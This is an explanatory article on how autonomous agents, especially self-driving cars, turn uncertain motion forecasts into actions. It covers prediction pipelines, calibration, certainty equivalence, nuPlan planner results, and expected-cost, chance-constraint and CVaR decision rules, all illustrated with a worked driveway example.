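# How autonomous agents should act on uncertain predictions

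## From forecast to action in a self-driving car

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal someone has set for it. To choose well, it needs a forecast of what will happen next, and that forecast can be wrong. The agent's design must therefore determine how much uncertainty should change its actions, such as whether a 5% chance of trouble calls for stopping, slowing slightly or doing nothing. Statisticians and control engineers have long studied this question, which now also arises for AI agents, language-model systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

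Self-driving cars forecast the movements of people and vehicles many times a second and must act on these uncertain forecasts at speed on public roads. A bad decision can kill someone, as happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car struck a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Driving is an unusually good place to study how agents should act on uncertain predictions because engineers have published many of their methods, and regulators have published reports on many of the failures.

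### The driving pipeline

Most self-driving software splits the job into stages. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation, in which predicting what other road users will do traditionally comes just before planning.

Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a picture of the surroundings. In the most common design, that picture is a list of objects, each with a record of where it has been (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*). The prediction stage uses those records and a map to estimate where each object may go. Some systems use a grid instead of a list and predict how likely it is that something will occupy each cell.

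The planner chooses the car's actions. *Planning component design*, from the manual for the open-source driving system Autoware, defines the planner's output as a target trajectory, which consists of a path and a speed profile. In version 2.0 of Autoware, a generator makes several candidate trajectories and a selector picks one. The control component then issues commands for steering angle, speed and acceleration, and in Autoware an adapter converts these into accelerator, brake and steering commands for the particular vehicle.

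A self-driving car repeats these steps many times a second. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* lists rates that its developers observed in a tutorial run, as reference values rather than requirements. The planner received predictions and issued a new trajectory 10 times a second, and control commands went out 33 times a second. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 1.4 metres between new trajectories.

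The forecast extends much further ahead than that. In *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018) at Uber's self-driving unit predicted six seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. In six seconds, the same car would travel more than 80 metres. So the car drives only the first small part of any plan before it discards the rest and makes a new one from fresh observations. This replanning reduces the problem a good deal because the car has dozens of chances to correct an error about the sixth second, though it may have no chance to correct one about the next half second.

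Newer designs separate the stages less sharply. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) outlines the robotaxi company's system. One encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and another, a vision-language model, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both feed a single decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectories. A separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories. Waymo does not explain how the decoder weighs one predicted future against another, so an outsider cannot tell what rule connects the forecasts to the plans.

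Uncertainty can also be lost between stages of the system, and a planner can't account for uncertainty it never receives, however good its rule for handling it. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss partly to thresholding. Suppose a detector is 60% sure that the shape between two hedges is a car. If its cut-off is 50%, it passes on a car to the next stage, without the remaining doubt. If it were 45% sure, it would pass on no car at all. Object classes lose uncertainty in the same way, because predictors typically take only the most likely one. A motorcycle that looks slightly more like a bicycle is therefore treated as a bicycle.

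### Kinds of forecast

A point forecast gives one future, without saying how likely the others are. A distribution forecast gives a set of possible futures with a probability for each. It is multimodal if it has several distinct likely futures, called modes, such as "pulls out" and "stops". A distribution can also have just one mode, as when a predictor draws a bell curve around each future position. This can represent uncertainty about exactly where the car will be, but not about which of two quite different things the driver will do.

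Averaging the modes can produce an impossible forecast. Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a parked van and will pass either 2 metres to the left of its centre or 2 metres to the right, with equal chances. A network trained to minimise average squared error must predict a single sideways position x, measured from the van's centre. Its average error is ½(x − 2)² + ½(x + 2)² = x² + 4, which is smallest at x = 0. The network therefore does best in training by predicting that the cyclist will ride through the middle of the van. Predicting a wide bell curve around x = 0 instead does not help much, because the curve still peaks at the middle of the van.

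The same thing happens with recorded traffic. When a vehicle approached an intersection where it might go straight or turn right, the single-trajectory model that Cui and colleagues tested predicted a path roughly halfway between the two. *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction For Autonomous Driving Applications* (2019), a review of the field, lists this convergence to the mean as a persistent weakness of single-mode forecasts.

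Cui and colleagues had the network output several trajectories, each with a probability, and changed the training objective. For each recorded scene, training finds the output trajectory closest to the path the driver took. It corrects only that trajectory's shape, then raises its probability and lowers the probabilities of the others. Over many scenes, the outputs specialise, so that one covers driving straight and another covers turning right.

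The team trained and tested the network on 240 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix. Predicting three trajectories instead of one reduced the average error modestly at one second ahead, from 0.34 metres to 0.23, and from 4.14 metres to about 2.3 at six seconds. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it scores only the best of the trajectories that the network rated at 20% or more, and having more trajectories to choose from tends to lower that error. However, adding trajectories was not enough by itself. When the team trained three trajectories on their probability-weighted average error, the six-second error stayed at 4.13 metres because all but one of the trajectories degenerated. Turns remained hard even for the better method, with errors above 5 metres for right turns, compared with 2.2 for going straight.

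The underlying difficulty is that each recording shows only one possible future. If a car pulled out, the recording can't also show it staying put. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) attributes two persistent faults in predictors to this limitation: they produce near-duplicates of one trajectory, and they give overlapping trajectories confidence scores too similar to rank them.

A planner may ignore most of a good multimodal forecast when it acts. In *CoPlanner*, Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2025) complain that many planners generate several futures and then act only on the most likely one. This avoids impossible predictions like the cyclist in the van, since the most likely future is something a person might do, but it treats a future with a 95% probability as if it were certain.

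Planning for an unlikely future without accounting for its probability is also dangerous. In an example from *Hilbert Space Embedding-based Trajectory Optimization for Multi-Modal Uncertain Obstacle Trajectory Prediction* (2023), another vehicle has a 5% chance of merging into the car's lane and a 95% chance of choosing the adjacent one. An optimiser that receives samples of the unlikely merge steers the car into the adjacent lane to avoid it, and the car collides with the other vehicle there.

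### Two kinds of doubt

Some uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues give the example of a construction site whose layout appears nowhere in the training data. More data, better inputs or a larger network would reduce this uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world. Drivers in identical positions do different things because they are heading to different places, or because one of them hesitates or gets distracted. More training data may establish that 30% of them pull out, but it can't make the prediction for any one driver certain. What counts as aleatoric depends somewhat on what one holds fixed. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for instance, counts sensor noise and limited range as aleatoric, though a better sensor would reduce both.

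*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) writes the total covariance of a forecast, a measure of its spread, as the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. One common way to separate them is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree.

Suppose five networks all predict a 30% chance that a car pulls out. A yes-or-no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), here 0.21, and all of it is aleatoric because the networks agree. If the networks instead predict 2%, 5%, 30%, 53% and 60%, the average is still 30% and the total variance is still 0.21. But the average of the five variances is now about 0.153, which is the aleatoric share. The remaining 0.057 comes from the spread between the networks' predictions and is the epistemic share.

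A planner that receives only "30%" cannot tell whether the networks agree, and it should respond differently depending on whether they do. If they agree, the obvious response is to watch the other driver a little longer. If they disagree, the car may be in a situation its training never covered, and the 30% is not very reliable. Agreement doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate either, because five networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake.

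Watching a vehicle a little longer can quickly resolve uncertainty about where it is going. In the intersection scene from Cui and colleagues, the model at first rated going straight slightly less probable than turning right. A fraction of a second later, after three timesteps, the vehicle was still going straight, and the predicted probability of a right turn had dropped sharply. No amount of training data could have removed the earlier uncertainty, because the driver had not yet shown which way they were going.

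Many predictors draw random samples, so their forecasts can change for reasons unrelated to the road. Wang and colleagues warn that drawing new samples at every cycle can make the forecast oscillate from one plan to the next, which hurts planning.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives each of 1,000 cars a 10% chance of pulling out, about 100 of them should pull out. The predictor understates the danger if 300 do, and overstates it if only 10 do, which makes the self-driving car slow down needlessly near driveways. Likewise, when a predictor gives a range with 90% confidence, the actual outcome should fall within that range 90% of the time.

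Calibration on its own is a fairly weak property. If 5% of all cars in driveways pull out, a predictor that assigns 5% to every car, including empty ones, is perfectly calibrated but no use to the planner. A good forecast also has to separate the cars that are more likely to pull out from the others.

Cui and colleagues checked calibration by grouping trajectories by stated probability and counting how often those in each group matched what happened. The observed frequencies were close to the stated probabilities. But a trajectory counted as a match if it was the closest of the three to the truth, so the probabilities could look right even in scenes where all three trajectories missed. About 95% of the test cases were vehicles going roughly straight, so calibration could also be good overall but poor for turns.

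Wang and colleagues found that most work on motion prediction produces probabilities without testing them against outcomes. They judge that current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel, complex or interactive ones. The reverse would be safer, because false confidence does the most damage in novel scenes. These errors also undermine planners that wait for a forecast to pass some threshold. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use 95% as an illustrative point at which a planner might treat another vehicle's cut-in as settled, and they note that the planner's next action is only as reliable as the inference behind that number.

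### A car in a driveway

A small example puts these pieces together. A self-driving car is travelling along a street. Ahead, another car creeps out of a driveway and will either stop or pull out into the lane, and the probability that it pulls out is p. The self-driving car has three options, with these costs:

| Action | Other car stops | Other car pulls out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep speed | 0 | 1000 |
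| Ease off and decide a second later | 2 | 10 |
| Brake hard at once | 20 | 20 |

The numbers are illustrative. The 1000 stands for a crash, the 2 for a little lost time, and the 10 for a firmer slowdown once the other car has started to pull out. Hard braking has a penalty of 20 whether or not the other car pulls out, because it is uncomfortable and risks a collision from behind. The table also assumes that p stays the same whatever the self-driving car does. This is a simplification, because real drivers look at approaching traffic before they pull out.

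Braking hard is never the best choice here, because easing off is better in both futures. The table still includes braking hard because real cars do it, and because they cannot always ease off instead. If the other car appears late enough, only the options in the top and bottom rows remain.

The choice between keeping speed and easing off depends on p. Over 10,000 such driveways, if one car pulls out, keeping speed every time gives a total loss of 1,000 and easing off every time gives 20,008, so keeping speed is better. If 100 cars pull out, keeping speed gives a loss of 100,000 and easing off gives 20,800, so easing off is better. The better action changes even though a point forecast would be "stops" in both cases and would be right at least 99% of the time.

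The better choice depends just as much on the penalty for each outcome. Suppose the forecast p is still one in a hundred, but failing to slow for a car that pulls out carries a penalty of only 20, the same as a hard brake, instead of 1000. Over the 10,000 driveways, the penalties then total 2,000 for keeping speed and 20,800 for easing off, so keeping speed is the better choice again.

The example also shows why calibration is hard to achieve where it matters most. The choice depends on whether p is nearer to one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and verifying the smaller figure takes a very large number of similar encounters. Common ways of scoring predictors do not help much. The error measure that Cui and colleagues used drops every trajectory with a probability below 20%, so a forecast could omit the possibility of the car pulling out and score no worse whenever the car stopped.

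The general problem is how uncertainty about a forecast should change which action an agent chooses, when the consequences of each action depend on which future occurs.

There are four main views on how the agent should act on an uncertain forecast. The first is that it needs no explicit distribution, because a good single forecast with fast replanning, or a driving policy learned directly from data, can deal with surprises. The second is that it should weigh each future by how likely it is and how bad it would be. The third is that it should prepare for each future separately, but begin with a shared first move that leaves it a workable way to continue after either "stops" or "pulls out". The fourth is that it should plan against a bounded set of futures and accept only a plan that stays safe in all of them, however unlikely some are.

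## The view that no explicit distribution is needed

Engineers have built two kinds of system that choose actions without an explicit probability for each future. One plans on the single most likely future and replans many times a second to correct its mistakes. The other is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a trajectory. Any uncertainty about other drivers stays inside the network instead of being passed between modules as a number.

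### Certainty equivalence

A theorem from the 1950s supports the first design. The economists Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) showed when a decision-maker can ignore the spread of a forecast without doing worse. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) lists the conditions as a linear model, a quadratic loss and additive disturbances. When all three hold, the best decision is to replace each unknown with its expected value and plan as though that value were certain. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence.

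A one-dimensional case shows why it works. A self-driving car is following another car, and the gap between them is e metres too long. Over the next second the self-driving car closes the gap by u metres, which it chooses, and the car ahead opens it by w metres, which nobody knows in advance. The forecast gives w a mean of m and a variance of σ². The new error is e − u + w. This is linear, and the disturbance is additive because w does not depend on u. Let the cost be the squared error plus a penalty r·u² for the effort of closing the gap. Averaged over all values of w, the cost is

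(e − u + m)² + σ² + r·u²

The variance is a separate term that does not depend on u, so the cost is smallest at u = (e + m)/(1 + r), which contains the mean of the forecast but not its variance.

With e = 4, m = 2 and r = 1, the car should close the gap by 3 metres. The loss is 18 if the forecast is exact. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 5 metres, the average loss rises to 43, but closing the gap by 3 metres is still best. Peersman and Smets, cited in *Seventy Years*, found the same pattern in a 1999 model of the euro area. Noisy measurements raised the loss from 1.03 to 1.60, but the best rule stayed the same except that it acted on estimates.

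The result also holds for longer plans. After the best choice of u, the remaining cost is r/(1 + r)·(e + m)² + σ², which is again quadratic in e. The variance therefore adds only a constant at the previous step too, and the same argument applies to every earlier step.

A planner can do well this way even with an imperfect model. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) analyses a controller that fits a linear model to data and treats it as correct. The controller's shortfall from the best possible performance grows with the square of the model's error, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. An earlier method explicitly allowed for model error, but its guaranteed limit on the shortfall shrank only in proportion to the error. For such problems, engineers may gain more by improving the model than by representing their uncertainty about it.

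However, the theorem concerns the mean, and many planners use the most likely future instead. The two are the same for a bell curve but can be far apart for a multimodal forecast, where the theorem does not justify planning on the most likely mode.

### What the driveway example breaks

Suppose the car in the driveway has a 5% chance of pulling out. A planner that uses only the most likely future, in which the car stops, keeps its speed. Its expected loss, the average over both futures weighted by their probabilities, is 0.05 × 1000 = 50, compared with 2.4 for easing off.

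Using the mean instead would not help. If pulling out puts the other car's nose 3 metres into the lane, the mean intrusion is 15 centimetres. The planner might shift sideways slightly, but it would not need to slow down.

The main problem is that the cost is not quadratic. In the table, passing the other car with 10 centimetres to spare has a cost of 0, and touching it has a cost of 1000. When the cost jumps like this, the spread of the forecast matters because it determines the probability of a collision. Having two modes does not by itself invalidate the theorem, since the derivation allows w to have any distribution with a finite variance.

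The dynamics are not fully linear either, because brakes have a limit. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that certainty equivalence remains optimal under such constraints when the controller plans one step ahead. Over longer horizons, it is optimal only in part of the state space. If the brakes might reach their limit later in the plan, the remaining cost is no longer a single parabola, and the variance no longer just adds a constant to it, so the variance can affect which action is best.

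The table is based on the assumption that the other driver does not react to the approaching car. If the driver did react, the disturbance would no longer be additive. The same is true when the effect of the car's own action is uncertain, as with brakes on a wet road. William Brainard showed in 1967 that the best response under this second kind of uncertainty is smaller than the certainty-equivalent one. If each intended metre of correction produces one metre on average with variance v, and effort is not penalised, the best correction for an error e is e/(1 + v). With v = 0.25, the best correction for a 4-metre error is 3.2 metres.

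### Replanning as a defence

Defenders of single-future planning can accept all this and reply that the car can change its plan. If the other car starts to pull out, the next forecast will reflect that, and the planner will brake a tenth of a second later.

Replanning works when enough road remains. A car travelling at 50 km/h stops in 24 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s², about the limit of comfort, and in 12 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s², the rate *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) sets for emergency stops. Replanning is therefore enough if the other car is 30 metres away when it visibly moves, but if it is only 10 metres away, the self-driving car can't stop in time however often it replans.

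Slowing to 40 km/h beforehand would have cut the emergency stopping distance from 12 metres to less than 8. But a planner that considers only the most likely future won't slow for this risk until "pulls out" becomes more likely than "stops". Although it can replan ten times a second, every plan it makes before then will ignore the 5% chance of "pulls out".

### A simple planner on nuPlan

The best-known evidence for simple forecasts comes from nuPlan, a simulator that uses 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It runs closed-loop tests, in which the planner's actions change what happens next. It scores each 15-second test from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and distance from danger. An at-fault collision usually reduces the score to zero. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets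 a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) built a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. It assumes that everything keeps its present speed and direction for eight seconds. It predicts that a car stopped in a driveway will stay there and that one creeping forward at half a metre per second will move 4 metres, and it attaches no probability to either prediction.

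The planner then generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each for four seconds, scores them and chooses the best. If that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

Over 1,118 test scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reacting traffic, while the best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. A hybrid version of PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

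The result is striking but provides less evidence about uncertainty than it seems to. When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecasts, the planner's score with reacting traffic fell only from 92 to 86, still far above the scores of the learned planners. So most nuPlan scenarios require little forecasting of any kind. The planner also had perfect information about its surroundings, could not change lanes, and chose trajectories with a scoring function very similar to the benchmark's.

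The reacting traffic may also have helped PDM-Closed. nuPlan's makers warned in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that a planner using IDM might have an unfair advantage among simulated cars that drive by a similar model. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *nuPlan-R* by replacing those cars with learned ones that nudge, yield and cut in more like human drivers. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while a learned planner called Diffusion Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On a random set, PDM-Closed still led by 90.6 to 88.5. The hard set's creators selected scenarios that PDM-Closed handled poorly, so it is also a harsh test of that planner.

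Learned planners have since caught up on the original benchmark. The table gives scores on the same 1,118 scenarios. The figures come from Le Large and colleagues, except those for PlanCNN, which come from Dauner and colleagues.

| Planner | Method | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PlanCNN | Learned from recordings | 73 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned from recordings | 89.9 | 82.4 |
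| FlowDrive | Learned from recordings | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, constant-velocity forecast | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by self-play in simulation | – | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and a version of FlowDrive, with a shared checker | 95.6 | 94.2 |

PDM-Closed still scores near the top. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a diffusion-based planner, averages 85.6 over six nuPlan settings, against 84.5 for PDM-Closed. A difference of about one point may not mean better driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reproduces the published PDM-Closed scores almost exactly. It also finds that another planner scored higher after reinforcement learning but had sharper peaks in jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

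PDM-Closed shows a larger weakness in unusual scenes. On interPlan, a set of 80 scenarios that includes crashed cars and jaywalkers, Le Large and colleagues report scores of 41 for PDM-Closed and 54 for Mosaic.

### A direct test of single-future planning

None of these comparisons isolates the choice between one forecast future and several. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It used 50 nuPlan scenes in which the self-driving car and another road user would reach the same spot at nearly the same time. One planner used only the most probable trajectory for each road user and replanned frequently. The other, a contingency planner, prepared separate continuations for different futures.

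The single-future planner collided in 10% to 18% of scenes, depending on the predictor, and the contingency planner in 2% to 8%. This is weaker evidence against relying on replanning than it looks, because the gap was just as large when the team gave both planners a perfect forecast, taken from the recording. The single-future planner still collided in 12% of scenes, against 2% for the other, so some of its disadvantage must come from differences unrelated to uncertainty. The contingency planner also drove more slowly, and with 50 scenes a single collision shifts a rate by two percentage points.

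The test did reveal a drawback of following the most likely future. When two futures have similar probabilities, their ranking can flip from one forecast to the next, and the plan flips with it. The single-future planner scored worst, about 0.58 out of 1, with the two predictors whose forecasts changed most between timesteps. It scored 0.70 with a crude but steady constant-velocity forecast, matching its score with the best learned predictors.

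### Forecast accuracy and driving performance

If a crude forecast can match a sophisticated one, a predictor's accuracy on recorded data may be a poor guide to how well a car drives with it. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with eight predictors and two planners in a simulator with crowded, mixed traffic. The simpler planner treated each forecast as certain, and the other, DESPOT, allowed for uncertainty. The team ran 50 scenarios per predictor in each experiment and scored the driving on safety, efficiency and comfort.

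A predictor's average error on recorded data had no significant relationship with how well the car drove. With DESPOT, the less accurate predictors tended to produce better driving. The relationship was much stronger when the team measured errors during the simulated drives, which closed 77% of the gap to a perfect correlation for the simpler planner and 70% for DESPOT. A recording can't show how other road users would have responded to the car's different behaviour. Eight predictors is a small sample for a correlation, but the direction was the same for both planners.

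The predictor's speed also affected driving performance. When DESPOT planned in real time, a constant-velocity predictor that took a millisecond led to a driving score of 0.753, while two neural networks that took 24 milliseconds led to scores of 0.637 and 0.616. When the simulator gave the planner thirty times as long, the networks led to scores of 0.742 and 0.753, close to the 0.761 for constant velocity. This supports the case for simple forecasts and fast replanning, since waiting for a better forecast leaves less time for planning.

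Later work also found that more accurate forecasts do not always lead to better driving. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested three learned predictors with the same planner in 9,059 scenarios. For all three, lower forecast error was associated with somewhat worse driving, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.40. Bouzidi and colleagues found that removing 86% of one predictor's parameters improved driving with the contingency planner, although it slightly increased the predictor's error on familiar data.

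These results show that the usual error measures miss much of what a planner needs, not that a distribution forecast is useless. A wider range of predicted futures is not always better. Da and colleagues found that the spread of the forecasts correlated strongly with driving performance for all three predictors, but negatively for two and positively for the third. A score that gave more weight to spread in dangerous scenes correlated with performance in the expected direction for all three, though the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.27.

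### One network from sensors to action

The second design has no separate forecast to measure. In the simplest case, developers record human drivers and train a network to reproduce their trajectories from the sensor data. If people usually ease off when a car creeps out of a driveway, the network learns to do the same. It doesn't need a value for p, because the drivers it copies already allowed for the risk.

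Reinforcement learning can produce the same behaviour without human examples. The network drives in simulation, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that lead to lower penalties. If one car in twenty pulls out, the average penalty is 50 for keeping speed and 2.4 for easing off, so training pushes the network towards easing off. The probability and the penalty both shape the network's weights, although neither appears there as a separate number. GIGAFLOW learned to drive this way, without any of the nuPlan recordings, and it beat PDM-Closed in tests where the other traffic reacted to the car.

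The best argument for leaving out explicit probabilities is that a policy can respond correctly to uncertainty without outputting a probability. But this requires training data that contains the unlikely futures. Suppose a car pulls out in one of every 200 encounters with some unusual kind of driveway, which is often enough to make easing off the better choice. If the training data includes 100 such encounters, there is a 61% chance that no car pulls out in any of them.

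A network that imitates human drivers can also average their choices, as the forecaster did with the cyclist and the van. Current designs therefore represent several possible trajectories. Some, such as DiffusionDrive, refine random noise into a trajectory step by step, so different noise can lead to different manoeuvres. Others, such as Hydra-MDP, score a large set of candidates, using scores learned from human drivers and rule-based planners. AutoVLA converts feasible trajectories into tokens and generates them much as a language model generates text.

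A trajectory may score low because it is dangerous, uncomfortable or merely unlike the training data, so its score is not the probability that another car will pull out.

Some newer networks bring back the forecast, but make it after choosing a preliminary plan. *V2X-WAM* (You, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that combines data from a car and from roadside sensors, proposes several trajectories and selects a preliminary one. The network then predicts which areas other traffic will occupy and how that traffic will move if the car follows this trajectory, and uses the prediction to refine the plan. Engineers can inspect the prediction, but the network makes it only for the preliminary trajectory.

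### Hidden doubt and explicit outputs

Critics object that nobody can audit a network's uncertainty if the network never states it. If a self-driving car hit another car in a driveway, investigators would want to know whether the system predicted that the other car would stay put, or predicted that it might move and kept going anyway. Fixing the first fault requires better forecasts, while fixing the second requires changing how the system chooses actions. Investigators also can't check calibration without stated probabilities.

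Supporters of this view reply that hand-designed interfaces lose information. Detection thresholds discard uncertainty about what was detected, and a list of bounding boxes doesn't record that a driver has turned their head. A network trained end to end can pass such details to the planner even if no engineer defined a field for them.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) offers a test of this reply. UniAD is a driving network with learned modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning. Its planner uses the other modules' internal features, but those modules also produce readable outputs, such as detected objects, forecasts and road masks. Look kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its planner with sixteen textbook methods, which received only the readable outputs.

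In 436 photorealistic closed-loop scenarios, nine of the sixteen beat UniAD's learned planner. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, while UniAD scored 32.0. Access to richer internal features had not made UniAD's planner better. However, UniAD is only one network, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

The readable outputs also helped explain some of the crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look could attribute the crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause remained unclear. The textbook planner brought no improvement in scenarios where another car steered at the self-driving car, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn.

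Readable outputs are also limited as evidence of how the planner decided, because in a network like UniAD the planner can rely on internal features that the displayed forecast does not reflect. A display of "5% pulls out" would not prove that the planner had used that figure.

Developers can instead keep the learned planner and check its trajectory separately, as Waymo does. In Mosaic, a checker rejects any trajectory that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds, and the car makes an emergency stop if no candidate passes. Le Large and colleagues counted 40 at-fault collisions without the checker and 16 with it. They judged ten of those 16 to be unavoidable and due to faults in the benchmark.

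Such a checker can veto a dangerous action without access to the network's uncertainty, but it needs its own forecast. Mosaic's checker assumes constant velocity, and Le Large and colleagues traced four of the remaining collisions to the limits of that assumption and to perception noise. If the car in the driveway has stopped, the checker predicts that it will stay there and allows the self-driving car to keep its speed.

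## The view that futures should be weighed by probability and cost

A planner could keep the whole forecast distribution and weigh each future by its probability and cost, rather than rely on one predicted future as Mosaic's checker does. Engineers mostly use one of three rules for this. In the driveway example, all three exclude keeping speed when the danger is large, but they give different results when it is small.

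### Three rules at the driveway

The simplest rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If future i has probability pᵢ, and action a would cost c(a, i) in that future, then

expected cost of a = Σ pᵢ · c(a, i)

At the driveway, this comes to 1000p for keeping speed, 2(1 − p) + 10p = 2 + 8p for easing off, and 20 for braking hard. Easing off beats keeping speed once p exceeds 2/992, or about 0.2%. If the other car appears too late for easing off, braking hard beats keeping speed only if p exceeds 2%. The figure for easing off is low partly because the car can then decide a second later, an advantage that a planner comparing only fixed trajectories would miss.

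An agent using this rule has to assign a cost to every outcome, including a crash. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) combines the probability of a collision with its severity, and averages several severity functions so that one value can cover different kinds of collision. The agent's decision depends heavily on the cost assigned to a crash. If that cost were 10,000 instead of 1,000, easing off would be better once the probability reached about 0.02%.

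A chance constraint avoids pricing the crash and limits its probability instead. The planner minimises ordinary costs, such as delay and discomfort, subject to

P(collision) ≤ ε

Suppose ε is 1% and p is 0.5%. The constraint permits keeping speed, which has no ordinary cost, so the planner chooses it. Keeping speed has an expected cost of 5 when crashes are counted, compared with 2.04 for easing off, and would lead to about 50 crashes over 10,000 such driveways. The planner has no reason to prefer a risk of 0.001% to one of 0.5%, because both are below the limit. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, object that a chance constraint also doesn't account for how severe each violation is.

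Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost over the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. To define it exactly, let VaR_τ(C), the value at risk, be the smallest number z for which P(C > z) ≤ τ. Then

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(C) dτ

With α = 1% and p = 0.5%, half of the worst 1% of cases are crashes if the car keeps its speed, so the CVaR is 500. If the car eases off, half of the worst 1% cost 10 and half cost 2, so the CVaR is 6.

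For these two actions, when p is below 1%, using CVaR has the same effect as multiplying p by 100. Easing off therefore becomes the better action when p reaches about one in 50,000, instead of one in 500. The table compares the rules at four probabilities.

| Chance that the car pulls out | Expected cost: keep speed / ease off | Keeping speed under a 1% crash limit | CVaR over the worst 1%: keep speed / ease off |
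|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 5% | 50 / 2.4 | Forbidden | 1000 / 10 |
| 0.5% | 5 / 2.04 | Permitted | 500 / 6 |
| 0.1% | 1 / 2.01 | Permitted | 100 / 2.8 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 / 2.00 | Permitted | 1 / 2.01 |

At a probability of 0.1%, minimising expected cost means keeping speed, while minimising CVaR means easing off. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue for a more cautious measure than the average. They ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a car's average behaviour is not to crash. The question is slightly unfair to expected cost, which includes the full cost of every crash, however rare. A defender of expected cost could add that anyone who wants to ease off at 0.1% has set the cost of a crash too low. In this example, raising that cost to 100,000 has almost the same effect as using CVaR. Majumdar and Pavone answer that adjusting costs until the robot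 seems careful enough easily becomes "cost function hacking", and can make the robot behave irrationally in situations the engineer did not consider.

### How risk adds up along a trajectory

A planner usually checks a trajectory at many instants and against several road users, so it has to combine many small probabilities into one. The usual tool is the union bound, or Boole's inequality:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

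The bound holds however the events are related, so if the collision probabilities at the checked instants sum to less than the limit, the chance of a collision at any of them is also below the limit. But the sum can count the same crash several times. Suppose the planner checks every tenth of a second, and the two cars would overlap at six checks in a row if the other car pulled out. If the chance of it pulling out is 0.5%, the sum is 3%, and a planner with a 1% limit rejects the plan. The true risk is still 0.5%, because all six overlaps depend on the same event. Checking twice as often would double the sum to 6% without changing the true risk.

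*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) showed that when errors follow a bell curve, the union bound, which sums the collision probabilities from each check, grows without limit as the planner adds checks. Treating the checks as independent does little better, because the estimate then approaches 100%. In one simulated robot problem with a true collision probability of about 1%, the union bound gave about 23% and the independence formula about 20%.

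Some planners divide the permitted risk equally in advance. With a limit η, m obstacles and H instants, each obstacle is allowed a risk of η/(mH) at each instant. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) criticises this practice as too conservative. With a 1% limit, five road users and 40 instants, each share is 0.005%, so one cyclist with a 0.01% chance of being in the way at one instant would rule out the whole plan. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) warns that overestimates like these can make every plan look infeasible, while other common approximations underestimate the risk and let unsafe plans through.

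Janson and colleagues point out that the extra caution may require little extra distance. The tails of a bell curve fall off so fast that a robot can cut a risk from 0.1% to 0.01% by keeping only about 20% further from the obstacle. This helps when the robot is unsure exactly where something is, but not much at the driveway, where the doubt is about what the driver will do. If the other car would block the whole lane, moving 20 centimetres to the side leaves the risk at 0.5%.

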